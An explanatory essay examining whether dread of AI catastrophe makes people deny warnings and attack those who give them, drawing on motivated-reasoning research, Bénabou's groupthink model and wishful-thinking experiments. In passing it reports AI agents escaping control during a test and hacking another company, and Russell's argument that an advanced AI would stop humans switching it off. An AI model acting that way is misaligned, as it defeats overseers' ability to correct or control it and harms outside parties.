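# Why people turn on those who warn of AI catastrophe: the motivated-reasoning explanation and its evidence

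## The claim that fear makes people attack the messenger

AI risk advocates argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They include computer scientists, employees of AI companies and campaigners, and their warnings have drawn both argument and abuse. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote in a post, as he resigned from the AI company Anthropic, that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post. A week later, in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the technology blogger Nathan Hamiel (2026) called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and said Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory".

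Some advocates have an explanation for replies like that one. The prospect of everyone dying, they argue, is so painful that people refuse to believe in it, and then turn on whoever raises the subject. The explanation joins four claims:

1. The prospect of an AI catastrophe is painful to think about.
2. That pain pushes people towards disbelief.
3. Disbelief turns into hostility towards the person who gives the warning.
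4. This process accounts for a sizeable share of the hostility that AI risk advocates meet.

Hostility here means attacking a person's motives, character, sanity or standing, rather than disagreeing with their argument. A single frightened person lashing out would make the first three claims true in at least one case. The claim about a sizeable share is much harder to establish, because it requires comparing fear with everything else that makes people hostile in public, such as money, politics, professional pride and contempt for an idea they think is silly.

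The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), gives the argument for worrying roughly as follows. Engineers build AI systems to pursue a fixed objective, and nobody can write down everything that people care about. A system far more capable than its makers would pursue its objective at the expense of whatever they left out. It would also stop them from switching it off, since it cannot reach its objective once it is off. Many researchers take this seriously without being sure of it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during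 a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts a run of such incidents, of which this was the first.

People dispute nearly every step of that argument, but the explanation from fear does not depend on who is right, because a false warning can frighten people away as easily as a true one.

### Motivated reasoning, denial and avoidance

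In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes influence how they reason, usually without their noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal that can have this influence. People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, so they tend to think harder and use the methods they consider most appropriate. A directional goal is the desire for one particular conclusion, and it leads people to use the beliefs and methods most likely to produce that conclusion. When advocates accuse their critics of motivated reasoning, they mean the directional kind.

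Kunda also argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion can believe it "only to the extent that reason permits". They still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they often have to accept the unwelcome answer. The bias enters through their search for evidence. For example, someone who wants to expect academic success recalls past successes more readily than failures, and does not notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories.

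This limit suggests how disbelief could turn into hostility. Few listeners can refute a technical argument about machine objectives on the spot. Accusing the speaker of something takes no technical knowledge, and if the accusation were true, it might be a respectable reason to discount the warning. So a person who badly wanted the warning to be false, but could find no flaw in it, might criticize the person who gave it instead. This mechanism is plausible, but it would mostly affect people who lack a decent counter-argument, since those who have one can use it.

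Kunda takes seriously an old objection to research on motivated reasoning. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment that supposedly showed it could also be explained without a motive. People could have drawn the flattering conclusion because it seemed more plausible given what they already believed. The same explanation could apply to AI. People who hear a forecast of extinction have also heard many earlier forecasts of the end of the world, all of them wrong, and could dismiss the new one on that record alone. Their disbelief by itself is therefore very weak evidence of what they want to be true.

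Kunda counts any wish people have about the outcome of their reasoning as a motive, so fear is only one possible motive. The fear explanation has to mean wishful thinking, the narrower case in which the motive is to feel better about the future. A researcher who dismisses the risk to protect a salary is also engaged in motivated reasoning, but not out of fear of extinction.

Denial is easily confused with information avoidance. Denial is discounting, reinterpreting or forgetting bad news one has already received, while information avoidance is choosing not to learn something for fear of what it may show. A patient who never opens the letter with the test results is avoiding information and has no dispute with the laboratory. A patient who opens it and decides that the laboratory mixed up the samples is in denial.

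### What advocates have said

The fullest statement of this claim comes from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Its *The difficult psychology of existential risk* argues that the warning clashes with comfortable beliefs people already hold, such as that they and their children will probably grow old. The clash causes discomfort, and it can be "easier to dismiss the messenger than to internalize the message". People therefore look for some other reason why scientists would say such things, such as that they take money from big technology companies, belong to a cult or want attention.

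PauseAI makes a weak and a strong version of this claim. The weak version is that the accusations "can be the result of fear and denial", which hardly anyone would dispute. The strong version is that the cult and conspiracy stories are so compelling primarily because they are comforting. PauseAI offers no evidence that comfort is the primary reason, and it lists several ordinary reasons why the stories catch on: companies often lie, many safety researchers work for AI companies, billionaires fund the research, and advocates are passionate and use a lot of jargon. PauseAI also argues that both stories are false, and Alexander argues the same about the corporate plot. They may well be right, but that would not explain why people believe the stories. Someone who generally distrusts technology companies could come to believe the conspiracy theory without feeling any fear.

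The order of events also fits the explanation poorly. PauseAI opens by observing that most people first respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that the fear often sets in only after they have thought about it for a long time. If so, the ridicule comes before the fear that is supposed to cause it. People may anticipate the fear and react to it in advance, but an onlooker could not see it at the moment of the ridicule, so finding it would take an experiment. PauseAI also lists the lack of an innate fear response among the obstacles to action, since AI resembles none of the things that people instinctively fear. Too much fear and too little fear could each be an obstacle for different people, but only too much fear supports the explanation.

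Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people who work on AI safety, discuss the same subject in a published dialogue. Ivanov thinks a big part of the denial comes from people believing what they want to believe, and recalls his mother telling him that she wanted him to be wrong. Meindertsma keeps meeting people who thank him and then say they would rather not go into it too much, because it sounds so bad. These anecdotes are second-hand, but they are better evidence than most that people feel pain and try to escape it, because the people in them report their own motives. Those people engage in wishful thinking and avoid information, but they are fairly polite and don't attack anyone.

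Meindertsma's own history further complicates the claim. For about seven years he thought about AI safety and took the argument seriously without feeling scared. Then, after seeing GPT-4, he pictured in detail how things could go wrong in his own life, and for perhaps two months he cried every few days. He calls his earlier detachment compartmentalization and suspects that it is common among people in the field. If people can hold a terrible belief without being distressed by it, they have no need to reject it, and disbelief is only one of several ways to cope. Meindertsma names two others: deciding that it would be good for machines to replace humanity, and trying to prevent the disaster. Both speakers add that their own side has coping mechanisms too.

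The bluntest version of the claim that fear leads to hostility is in a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. Its pseudonymous writer, A. Nobody, argues that when people can neither refute an argument nor accept it emotionally, they often attack the person who makes it, as a "coping mechanism". A. Nobody predicts such attacks if the essay's argument about human extinction gains attention, and writes that this "has not yet happened". One expected attack is that the writer lacks credentials. This criticism could be a defence against fear, but readers who cannot check a technical argument also have an ordinary reason to ask who is making it.

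Better-known advocates make a different complaint. Russell writes that a great deal of effort has gone into "various forms of denial", and gives examples from AI researchers: calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world; we can always switch the machine off; worrying now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell adapted the article from the book *Human Compatible*, which puts the worst examples in a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks", as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) notes. Nearly all of these are arguments about machines that Russell considers bad, rather than attacks on people.

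The clearest exception in the article comes from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni likened the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the fears of weavers who threw their shoes into the looms, and wrote that when we do not know what a technology will do, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell calls this a classic ad hominem. Etzioni's argument also appeals to fear, but he attributes the fear to the people giving the warnings. Russell does guess at the motive behind a report that doubted whether superhuman robots were even possible. He suggests tribalism, with AI researchers defending their field against what they took to be an attack, and does not mention dread of extinction.

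The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compares the reception of AI risk to the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, a satire in which scientists fail to get anyone to act on an object about to hit the Earth. Tegmark writes that the most influential responses to the risk from superintelligence have been "denial, mockery, and resignation". He considers salaries as a cause, since most AI researchers get money from the industry directly or indirectly, and then offers what he calls more innocent explanations. People are bad at forecasting exponential change, and they find it hard to fear what they have never experienced. The second explanation is nearly the opposite of the claim that people are too frightened to believe the warnings. Tegmark does say that most people who take human-level AI seriously seem scared or excited, but he says this leads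 them to change the subject to lesser risks.

There is also one first-hand account, which PauseAI quotes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who came late to the subject of AI risk, said he had not wanted to think too much about the danger because it was hard to accept "in terms of your ego and feeling good about what you do". Bengio is describing motivated reasoning in himself, which deserves more weight than a claim that one's opponents are guilty of it. However, he describes professional self-regard rather than fear, and avoiding the subject rather than attacking those who raised it.

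As a group, the prominent advocates claim that their critics have motives or biases. The more specific claim that dread leads to disbelief, and disbelief to attack, comes mainly from PauseAI and A. Nobody.

### Denial of AI progress

Other writers use "denial" to mean the refusal to accept that AI is powerful or improving. In a late-2025 article for VentureBeat, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg argued that the public was embracing talk of an AI bubble and of "AI slop" because it could not face the loss of human "cognitive supremacy". He called this denial the first stage of grief and the bubble story "a societal defense mechanism". Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* uses the same stages, which come from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, to sort theories of what AI is. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk finds three forms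 of denialism in the press, which he dismisses as "little more than cope": that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot" repeating patterns in text, and that it will have little economic effect.

A person can reject all three and still think extinction far-fetched, or call chatbots useless today and still worry a good deal about the machines of 2040. The two kinds of denial are connected in one way, because a person who thinks AI has stalled has little reason to fear superintelligence soon. But if anyone had evidence that people resist news of AI progress, it would point to fear of losing jobs and to wounded pride at least as much as to fear of death.

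In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, a reply to a version of Rosenberg's piece on the site Big Think, the lawyer Richard Stevens makes the good objection that Rosenberg names no actual denier. (The VentureBeat article mentions only "pundits" and "influencers".) Stevens also points out that Rosenberg conflates denialism with denial. Denialism is the rejection of established facts against strong evidence, while denial is a common psychological reaction to something unpleasant, and a difference of opinion about chatbots proves neither. Mounk does name someone, the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and said that she had never used ChatGPT, but her reaction appears to be disgust rather than fear.

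Many of the doubters were wrong about progress. In October 2026, Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* reviewed sceptical forecasts by the psychologist Steven Pinker that newer models had overtaken. The last example was an OpenAI model that had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. But Alexander attributes these errors there to stubbornness, and fear is only one of many reasons people make bad forecasts.

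### Hostility, criticism and indifference

By September 2026 the label had appeared in headlines in its other sense, as in Futrelle's article in *The Nation* about "AI risk deniers". The label is so broad that it covers people who behave quite differently.

Criticism, however sharp, is disagreement with the argument. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, answered the wave of warnings that followed Coxon's resignation by saying that he worries more about some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. That is a claim about the world, even if an advocate may find it complacent. The same article can contain both criticism and hostility, so it makes more sense to sort remarks than people. Hamiel criticizes the extinction claim by calling it preposterous, but the rest of the same sentence, about the psychosis factory, is about Coxon's sanity.

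Some personal attacks in the AI debate are hard to attribute to fear. Alexander accused Pinker of personally attacking people who worry about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that the dangers of AI are real but suggested that "doomerism may be counterproductive", and, by Alexander's account, denied having made such attacks. Alexander's reply called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and promised to move on from the arguments to "directly impugning your honor". The reply contains a good deal of joking, including the remark that Alexander proposed a debate because California law forbids challenging Pinker to a duel, but it still attacks Pinker's character. Alexander believes the warning, so he has no comforting disbelief to protect. Public argument produces some hostility on every side, and any estimate of how much comes from fear has to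 subtract that amount first.

Indifference is a separate reaction, and probably a much more common one. PauseAI observes that most people who learn about extinction risks carry on as if they had learned nothing. Joe Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a new form of cheap nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next 50 years. He thinks most of us would hold off, yet comparable claims about AI have become part of normal debate with far less reaction than one would expect. Wiggins points to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. On this account, people are indifferent because the danger provokes too little feeling.

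Indifference is not evidence of hostility, or of the fear that supposedly causes it. A person who shrugs off a warning has attacked nobody, and probably shrugs because the warning doesn't cause the pain that the explanation assumes. Some indifferent people may be hiding terror, as an advocate of the explanation could reply. But if a shrug counts as hidden terror and an insult counts as open terror, every reaction short of agreement confirms the explanation, and nothing people do could count against it.

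## A formal model of denial and the silencing of bad news

The motivated-reasoning explanation fits every reaction short of agreement, so it must be stated more strictly before anyone can test it. Economists have done this for its first two claims, that a bad prospect is painful to think about and that this pain pushes people towards disbelief. In their models, a hopeful belief comforts people but leads them to make worse decisions. The models also predict that people will face bad news when the harm from those decisions would outweigh the comfort.

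### Comfort against accuracy

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or pain that people feel now from what they expect to happen later, such as the enjoyment of a holiday in the weeks before it, or the dread of a biopsy result. It means that people can gain from a false belief, whereas in standard economic theory a belief matters only as a guide to action, and nobody gains by being wrong. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory to people who have such feelings while they wait to learn an outcome, and showed that the feelings can make their choices inconsistent over time.

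If expecting something bad can itself be painful, a false but comforting belief has some benefit. But people also act on their beliefs, and someone who wrongly expects to be rich will save too little. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker assumed that people hold the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being over time, counting both the comfort of optimism and the damage from bad decisions. In their model, a little optimism usually makes people better off. People with accurate beliefs are already making the best choice available, so a slight error does them almost no harm, while their comfort rises in proportion to the error. People are less optimistic when mistakes would do more damage.

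Brunnermeier and Parker were writing about investors and savers, but their model also has an implication for AI. Most members of the public can do very little about superintelligence, so a comforting but mistaken belief about it would barely affect their decisions. The head of an AI company would lose more by making the same mistake. If wishful thinking works this way, denial should be most common among the people with the least power over the outcome.

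### Bénabou's model of groupthink

Brunnermeier and Parker mostly look at one person's beliefs at a time. The economist Roland Bénabou wanted to know what happens when people who depend on one another all receive the same bad news. The model in Bénabou (2013), *Groupthink*, has four steps:

1. Everyone in a group sees the same news about a joint project. With probability q the news is good, and the project's expected value, θ, is positive. Otherwise the news is bad, and θ is lower and possibly negative.
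2. Each person either faces bad news or denies it, consciously or not. Those who deny it carry on as if it had been good. Denial has a cost, m, which could be the strain of repressing a thought or the trouble of avoiding certain people.
3. Each person decides whether to put effort into the project, at a cost c. While they wait for the result, they feel hope or dread about the payoff they expect. The weight s is how much those feelings matter to them.
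4. The project ends and everyone receives a payoff.

A person's payoff is U = θ[αe + (1 − α)e′]. Here e is 1 if the person makes the effort and 0 if they don't, and e′ is the average effort of everyone else. The share of the payoff that depends on the person's own effort is α, and the share that depends on other people's is 1 − α. When θ is negative, effort does damage. For example, a bank employee who keeps buying bad mortgages hurts themselves a little and hurts their colleagues too. A discount factor, δ, shrinks payoffs that arrive later.

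People in the model cannot simply choose to believe what they like. Those who habitually bury bad news have reason to distrust their cheerful memories, because they would have the same memories if the news had been bad. Bénabou's main case assumes that they allow for this exactly. If q is their confidence, before any news comes, that it will be good, and λ is the share of bad news they usually face, then their confidence that remembered good news was really good is q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)]. This equals 1 for someone who always faces bad news and q for someone who never does.

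Bénabou's main result is that denial can spread from one person to another when it harms them both. Suppose that continuing to work after bad news does harm. People who deny the news keep working and make everyone's prospects worse. A colleague who accepts the news then has more to dread, and so has a stronger reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion" and gives Enron and Lehman Brothers as examples of firms that were susceptible to it.

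The result reverses when other people's blind effort is helpful. A losing sports team, for example, still does better when its players keep trying. Their optimism improves the prospects of a teammate who recognizes that the team is losing, which makes the truth easier to accept, so denial by some players discourages denial in others.

None of this requires people to copy each other, fear the group's disapproval or infer that others know something they don't. In an online appendix to *Groupthink*, Bénabou shows that people only need to see others carrying on and realize that this makes their own future worse. They don't even need to understand why the others are doing it.

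This matters for AI because denial in the model spreads through what people do, whatever they say. Coxon claimed in the resignation post that AI's developers believe it could kill everyone. If they keep building it, a listener who accepts the warning has to live with the danger and with knowing that nobody is stopping. On Bénabou's logic, that gives the listener more reason to reject the warning than if the companies had stopped. No one has tested this for AI, and Bénabou was writing about firms, bureaucracies and markets.

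### A worked example

In this example, half of each person's outcome depends on their own effort (α = 0.5). Effort lowers a person's payoff by 1, and denial lowers it by 4.5. News is good with probability 0.8. The project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news. Both s and δ are 1, so people care as much about the waiting as about the result. After bad news, each person's total payoff is as follows.

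| | Everyone else faces the news | Everyone else denies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face the news | 0 | −10 |
| Deny the news | −0.5 | −9.5 |

The losses from denial total 10.5 in both columns: 4.5 from the denial itself, 1 from the effort that follows, and 5 from the damage that this effort later does to the person who makes it. Only the comfort that denial brings differs between the columns.

If everyone else faces the news, they stop work and there is nothing to dread, so a person who also faces it gets a payoff of 0. A person who denied it would gain 10 from false hope but lose 10.5, so denial isn't worth it.

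If everyone else denies the news, their effort will do 5 of damage to a person who faces it, and dreading that damage beforehand is a further loss of 5. Denial replaces this dread with hope, which is worth only 6 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) because habitual deniers think there is a 20% chance that their good news was originally bad. Going from −5 to 6 is still a gain of 11, slightly more than 10.5.

So a group of realists stays realistic and a group of deniers stays in denial, even though both groups have the same fears, stakes and news. Knowing exactly how frightened people are is therefore not enough to tell whether they are in denial. A person working alone, whose fate depended entirely on their own effort (α = 1), would face the news, because they would get 0 from facing it and −5.5 from denying it.

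In the example, both patterns are possible only when s lies in a narrow range, between about 0.95 and 1.05. Below that range everyone faces the news, and above it everyone denies it. More generally, such a range exists only if the harm done by other people's denial is large compared with the ordinary attraction of believing good news. Formally, (1 − q)(θ after good news − θ after bad news) must be smaller than (1 − α) times the size of the loss after bad news. In the example, these two quantities are 4 and 5.

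The assumption about self-awareness matters less. If people never doubted their own memories, denial in a group of deniers would yield −5.5 instead of −9.5, making it even more tempting, but a group of realists would still stay realistic.

Worse news can reduce denial. If the −10 becomes −15, a person surrounded by deniers gets −15 from facing the news and −15.5 from denying it, so denial ends because acting on a false belief now does too much harm. If the figure stays at −10 but only a fifth of each person's fate depends on their own effort (α = 0.2), everyone denies the news, whatever the others do. Bénabou finds that worse news can drive a realistic group into denial when people's fates are linked closely enough, and that otherwise sufficiently bad news can make people "snap out" of denial.

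AI risk advocates who say that people reject their warning because it is so terrible are assuming that the first effect is stronger. That might be true for extinction, because everybody would share the same fate, nobody could leave, and most individuals have almost no influence on the result. These are close to the conditions under which Bénabou expects collective denial. But this is a matter of degree, and the theory alone cannot determine which effect is stronger.

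Bénabou also models information avoidance, in which people prefer to find out later. If other people's ignorance leads them to take risks that fall on everyone, the possible outcomes become more extreme and finding out becomes more frightening, so ignorance spreads much as denial does. This version fits the people who thank Meindertsma and then say they would rather not go into it.

### When a group wants the messenger silenced

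In the example, collective denial after bad news leaves each person with −9.5 when they could all have had 0. Less obviously, denial also reduces the benefit of good news. People who always face bad news can fully enjoy good news and get 19 from it, while habitual deniers get only 15 because they can never be sure that they haven't suppressed bad news. Averaged over good and bad news, a habit of denial leaves each person 5.1 worse off. Before any news arrived, they would all vote to prevent denial.

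Suppose the news is bad, everyone has denied it, and a messenger reminds them of it. In Bénabou's model, the messenger cares less about hope than the others do, or has different stakes. Whether the group should welcome the messenger depends on when the reminder comes and how many people it reaches.

Suppose the bad news reaches one person before anyone has made the effort. That person stops work, which saves 1 in effort and 5 in damage, or 6 in total. But everyone else carries on, so the person's 6 of hope turns into 5 of dread, a loss of 11. They end up 5 worse off for having listened.

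If the same reminder reaches everybody, they all stop, and the damage never happens. Each person loses 6 in hope but avoids 1 in effort and 10 in damage, so they end up 5 better off and ought to be grateful. But Bénabou notes that this takes full coordination. A person who hears a warning and cannot tell whether anyone else is listening is in much the same position as the person who was reminded alone.

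People who warn of AI catastrophe nearly always start with a few listeners at a time. For an ordinary person who cannot stop AI development, believing the warning causes dread without making them any safer, so on this model their reluctance to listen is reasonable from their own point of view. If so, a warning should be easier to accept when it comes with evidence that many others are ready to act on it. This is an inference from the model, but it could be tested.

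Once people have made the effort, the warning comes too late to help anyone. It only replaces 6 units of hope with 10 of dread, a loss of 16 for each listener, however many people hear it. Bénabou writes that people will then refuse to listen, or may even try to "kill the messenger". In the model, this means accepting another loss in order to forget, and if that loss is still 4.5, it is much smaller than the 16 they avoid.

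The group's later refusal to listen also encourages denial at the start, since people can bury bad news more confidently if they expect that nobody will be able to dig it up. This is Bénabou's argument for protecting dissent in advance, through free speech, an independent press, legal protection for whistle-blowers or the appointment of a devil's advocate. Such rules make it likely that bad news will come back in a form that is hard to ignore, which lowers the value of denying it. In the example, even a chance of a few per cent that the news would resurface after the effort was made would be enough to make people face it from the beginning. (The chance can be that small only because denial has an advantage of just 0.5 there.)

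When people care a great deal about hope (s = 3), collective denial after bad news yields a payoff of 2.5, compared with 0 for facing it. The whole group then prefers not to know, even if a messenger could reach everyone in time to stop the damage. Bénabou calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Yet before the news arrives, the same people would still want dissent protected, because a habit of denial lowers their average payoff by 9.1. They lose far more from it when the news is good than they gain when the news is bad. In a chart in his slides on *Groupthink*, Bénabou describes free-speech protections as something that "may be needed" when people care less about hope and is "always needed" when they care more.

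That last conclusion depends heavily on self-awareness. If people never suspected their own memories, denial would not spoil good news. With s at 3, a habit of denial would then make them better off by 2.9 on average, and they would have no reason to protect the messenger, even in advance. Bénabou acknowledges in a footnote that such gains are possible. If people are unaware of their biases, as Brunnermeier and Parker assume, the case for protecting dissent has to rest on the damage denial does rather than on everyone's agreement beforehand. With s at 1, that case still holds, since even people with no self-awareness lose 1.1 on average through denial.

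### Real cases, and what the model leaves out

Bénabou's appendix collects cases of ignored warnings from official inquiries and press reports. In 1997 Brooksley Born, who led the US commission that regulates futures trading, was concerned that unregulated derivatives could threaten the economy and called for more disclosure. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, fiercely opposed this. In 1998 Congress froze the commission's regulatory authority for six months, and Born left the following year. At the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the chief risk officer warned of a housing bubble and later lost the job in a reorganization. After foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia, managers turned down a team's request for images of the damage.

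These people did meet resistance for bringing bad news, and some of them suffered for it. But the cases are weak evidence that comfort was the motive. Bénabou picked them after the disasters, and ignored warnings that turn out to be wrong seldom lead to an official inquiry. Money and careers were also at stake. Bénabou answers that greed cannot fully explain the resistance, because many insiders invested their own savings on the optimistic view. Employees of the bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. Managers who packaged mortgages for a living were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. This is good evidence that they believed what they said, but it doesn't show that they believed it in order to feel better. People can be sincerely wrong without any motive, as the critics of the 1970s pointed out to psychologists. Bénabou says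 that nobody had yet made a formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market.

Even if comfort was the motive, the bankers were presumably worried about their jobs and pensions. The weight s applies to any payoff a person looks forward to or dreads. In Bénabou's version of the model for asset markets, people who already hold more of a risky asset have a stronger reason to deny bad news about it. By the same reasoning, an AI investor who dismisses warnings to avoid worrying about the value of their shares would be engaged in wishful thinking, whether or not they fear human extinction.

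Bénabou's closest example to AI is global warming, which the paper mentions as a problem that one person can do little to affect. The appendix also uses it to illustrate a variant of the model in which the bad news is a crisis that calls for action. People who deny the crisis do nothing, and their inaction makes things worse for everyone else, so both facing up to the crisis and "fatalistic inertia" can be self-sustaining. For AI, the main model would describe companies that keep building after a warning, and the variant would describe a public that does not act on the warning.

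Both versions assume that the bad news is genuine. Everyone sees the same signal, and nobody in the model has an honest reason to doubt it. The signal lowers the project's expected value, though the project could still turn out well. People disagree about what the evidence on AI shows, but the model includes no critic who has read the arguments and found them weak. An observer who did not already know whether a warning was true could not tell a group that silences a correct warning from one that rightly ignores a crank. Using the model to explain why people reject the case for AI risk therefore assumes that the case is sound.

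People in the model also never replace good news with bad, since that would make them less comfortable and bring no benefit. Bénabou leaves mass panics for further research. The model can therefore describe complacent critics, but it can't show whether some advocates are too frightened.

Finally, the model leaves out anger. People refuse to listen, and they bear the cost m to forget. They don't call the messenger a fraud or a lunatic, and the payoffs give them no pleasure from doing so. Bénabou does remark that when people have different stakes, a dissenter's motives "may also be suspect", but that suspicion would be a sensible response to a conflict of interest, even without fear. One could stretch the model by treating an insult as a way of explaining the news away and counting the effort of delivering the insult as part of m. People would then attack messengers whose credibility they could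 easily damage, and only when the attack made the warning easier to disbelieve. But someone who wants to forget a warning would usually find it easier to change the subject than to write a public denunciation of the person who gave it.

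## Experiments on whether dread produces disbelief

Bénabou's model assumes that people will distort a belief to escape dread. To test this, an experimenter has to make one conclusion more frightening than another while keeping the evidence for both equally good. Economists and psychologists have done this mostly with small threats, such as the loss of a few pounds sterling, and their results only partly support the claim that dread leads to disbelief.

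### Electric shocks and tilted patterns

The best evidence for the claim comes from Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, who ran five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants saw a striped patch on a screen for about a seventh of a second and said whether it tilted slightly to the left or right. One direction was dangerous, and if the patch had tilted that way, the participant had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. The researchers had adjusted the shock for each person until they rated it 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain.

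Participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock came, and accuracy could earn them money, so their best policy was to report what they saw. But those who could convince themselves they had seen the harmless pattern would have a more comfortable wait. Doing so would raise their accuracy on harmless patterns and lower it on dangerous ones, so Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. An unbiased person scores 0, someone who always sees the harmless pattern scores 100, and someone who always sees the dangerous one scores −100. The dangerous direction kept changing, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce a bias.

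The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | Judge the tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Judge the tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 426 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
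| 4 | 407 | Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | Judge the tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.50, or a missed gain of £0.50 | About 14 for losses, about −5 for gains |

Over the first four experiments, participants were right 78.1% of the time about harmless patterns and 69.8% of the time about dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over guessing by nearly a third, though they were still usually right.

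Fear does not seem to have simply made participants answer more erratically. Their accuracy when there was nothing to lose was close to their average under threat, and lay between their scores for harmless and dangerous patterns. The bias also does not seem to come from participants believing, despite the instructions, that their answers could ward off a loss. In a later quiz, 81% correctly identified what had caused the losses, and they were about as biased as the rest (8.3 points, against 9.7 for the others).

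The bias was larger when the pattern was harder to see. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest, and only the last was statistically significant. Wishful thinking also increased in the other three experiments when the evidence was more ambiguous.

Paying people to be accurate made much less difference. In the second experiment, raising the prize for a correct answer from £0.10 to £8 left the bias at about 17 points. In the third, raising it from £0.05 to £10 had no clear effect either. Participants took longer to answer when the prize was large and said they concentrated harder, but trying harder didn't help them see a brief flash any better.

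In the fourth experiment, participants could do better by counting the dots, which they saw for 40 seconds. The larger prize reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted, and the 36 people who always counted showed little of it at either prize. Participants chose whether to count, so those who counted may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, the most likely explanation is that effort reduced the bias by making the evidence clearer.

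### Why worse threats did not produce more denial

Like the AI risk advocates who think extinction is too painful to accept, Engelmann and colleagues expected a worse threat to produce more denial. In their model, the amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is its probability after a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much a person suffers from anticipating it. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. So wishful thinking should increase in proportion to how bad the outcome is, and fall as the prize for accuracy grows.

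The second experiment tested this by comparing losses of £0.10 with losses fifty times as large. Average anxiety about losing money rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale when the loss was larger. But wishful thinking rose by only about 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for a rise of about six points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it did not find the large effect that the formula implies.

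The researchers concluded that people do not weigh the comfort of a false belief against the harm it could do, at least in small steps. They proposed that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, but not beyond it. If that is right, a person will take whatever comfort the evidence leaves room for, whether the threat is small or large. This also counts against Brunnermeier and Parker's assumption that people are less optimistic when mistakes would do more damage. The head of an AI company might then be as prone to wishful thinking as a member of the public who has no influence over AI.

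In the fifth experiment, 300 people started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared. Another 300 gained £0.50 whenever the good pattern appeared. Both groups faced the same distribution of earnings over 32 rounds, but only the people facing losses engaged in wishful thinking. Those who could gain money were about 5 points better at recognizing the disappointing pattern than the welcome one. Some of them may have been hedging, since a correct answer of "no gain" still gave them a chance of winning the prize for accuracy.

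Engelmann and colleagues take this as a sign that negative emotions such as anxiety drive wishful thinking, but their figures suggest the connection is fairly weak. Describing the money as a loss instead of a gain raised average anxiety by 0.44 points on the five-point scale and changed the bias by about 19 percentage points. Making the loss fifty times larger raised anxiety by 0.76 points but hardly changed the bias. More anxious people tended to be more biased, but the correlation was weak. The prospect of losing something seems to matter much more than the amount of dread it causes. For AI, this suggests that people might resist a warning that they will lose everything more than they would resist a forecast that they will miss out on something wonderful. It does not suggest that extinction must provoke the most resistance simply because it is the worst loss.

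### Hopeful guesses and hopeful beliefs

Earlier experiments had mostly offered people gains, and their results were mixed. Engelmann and colleagues describe an unpublished 2011 study by Guy Mayraz that found wishful thinking and a later replication attempt that found pessimism. Another study found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. In Barron's *Belief Updating* (2021), participants learned their starting chance of winning a prize, from one in six to five in six, and then received further information. They gave good and bad news about equal weight.

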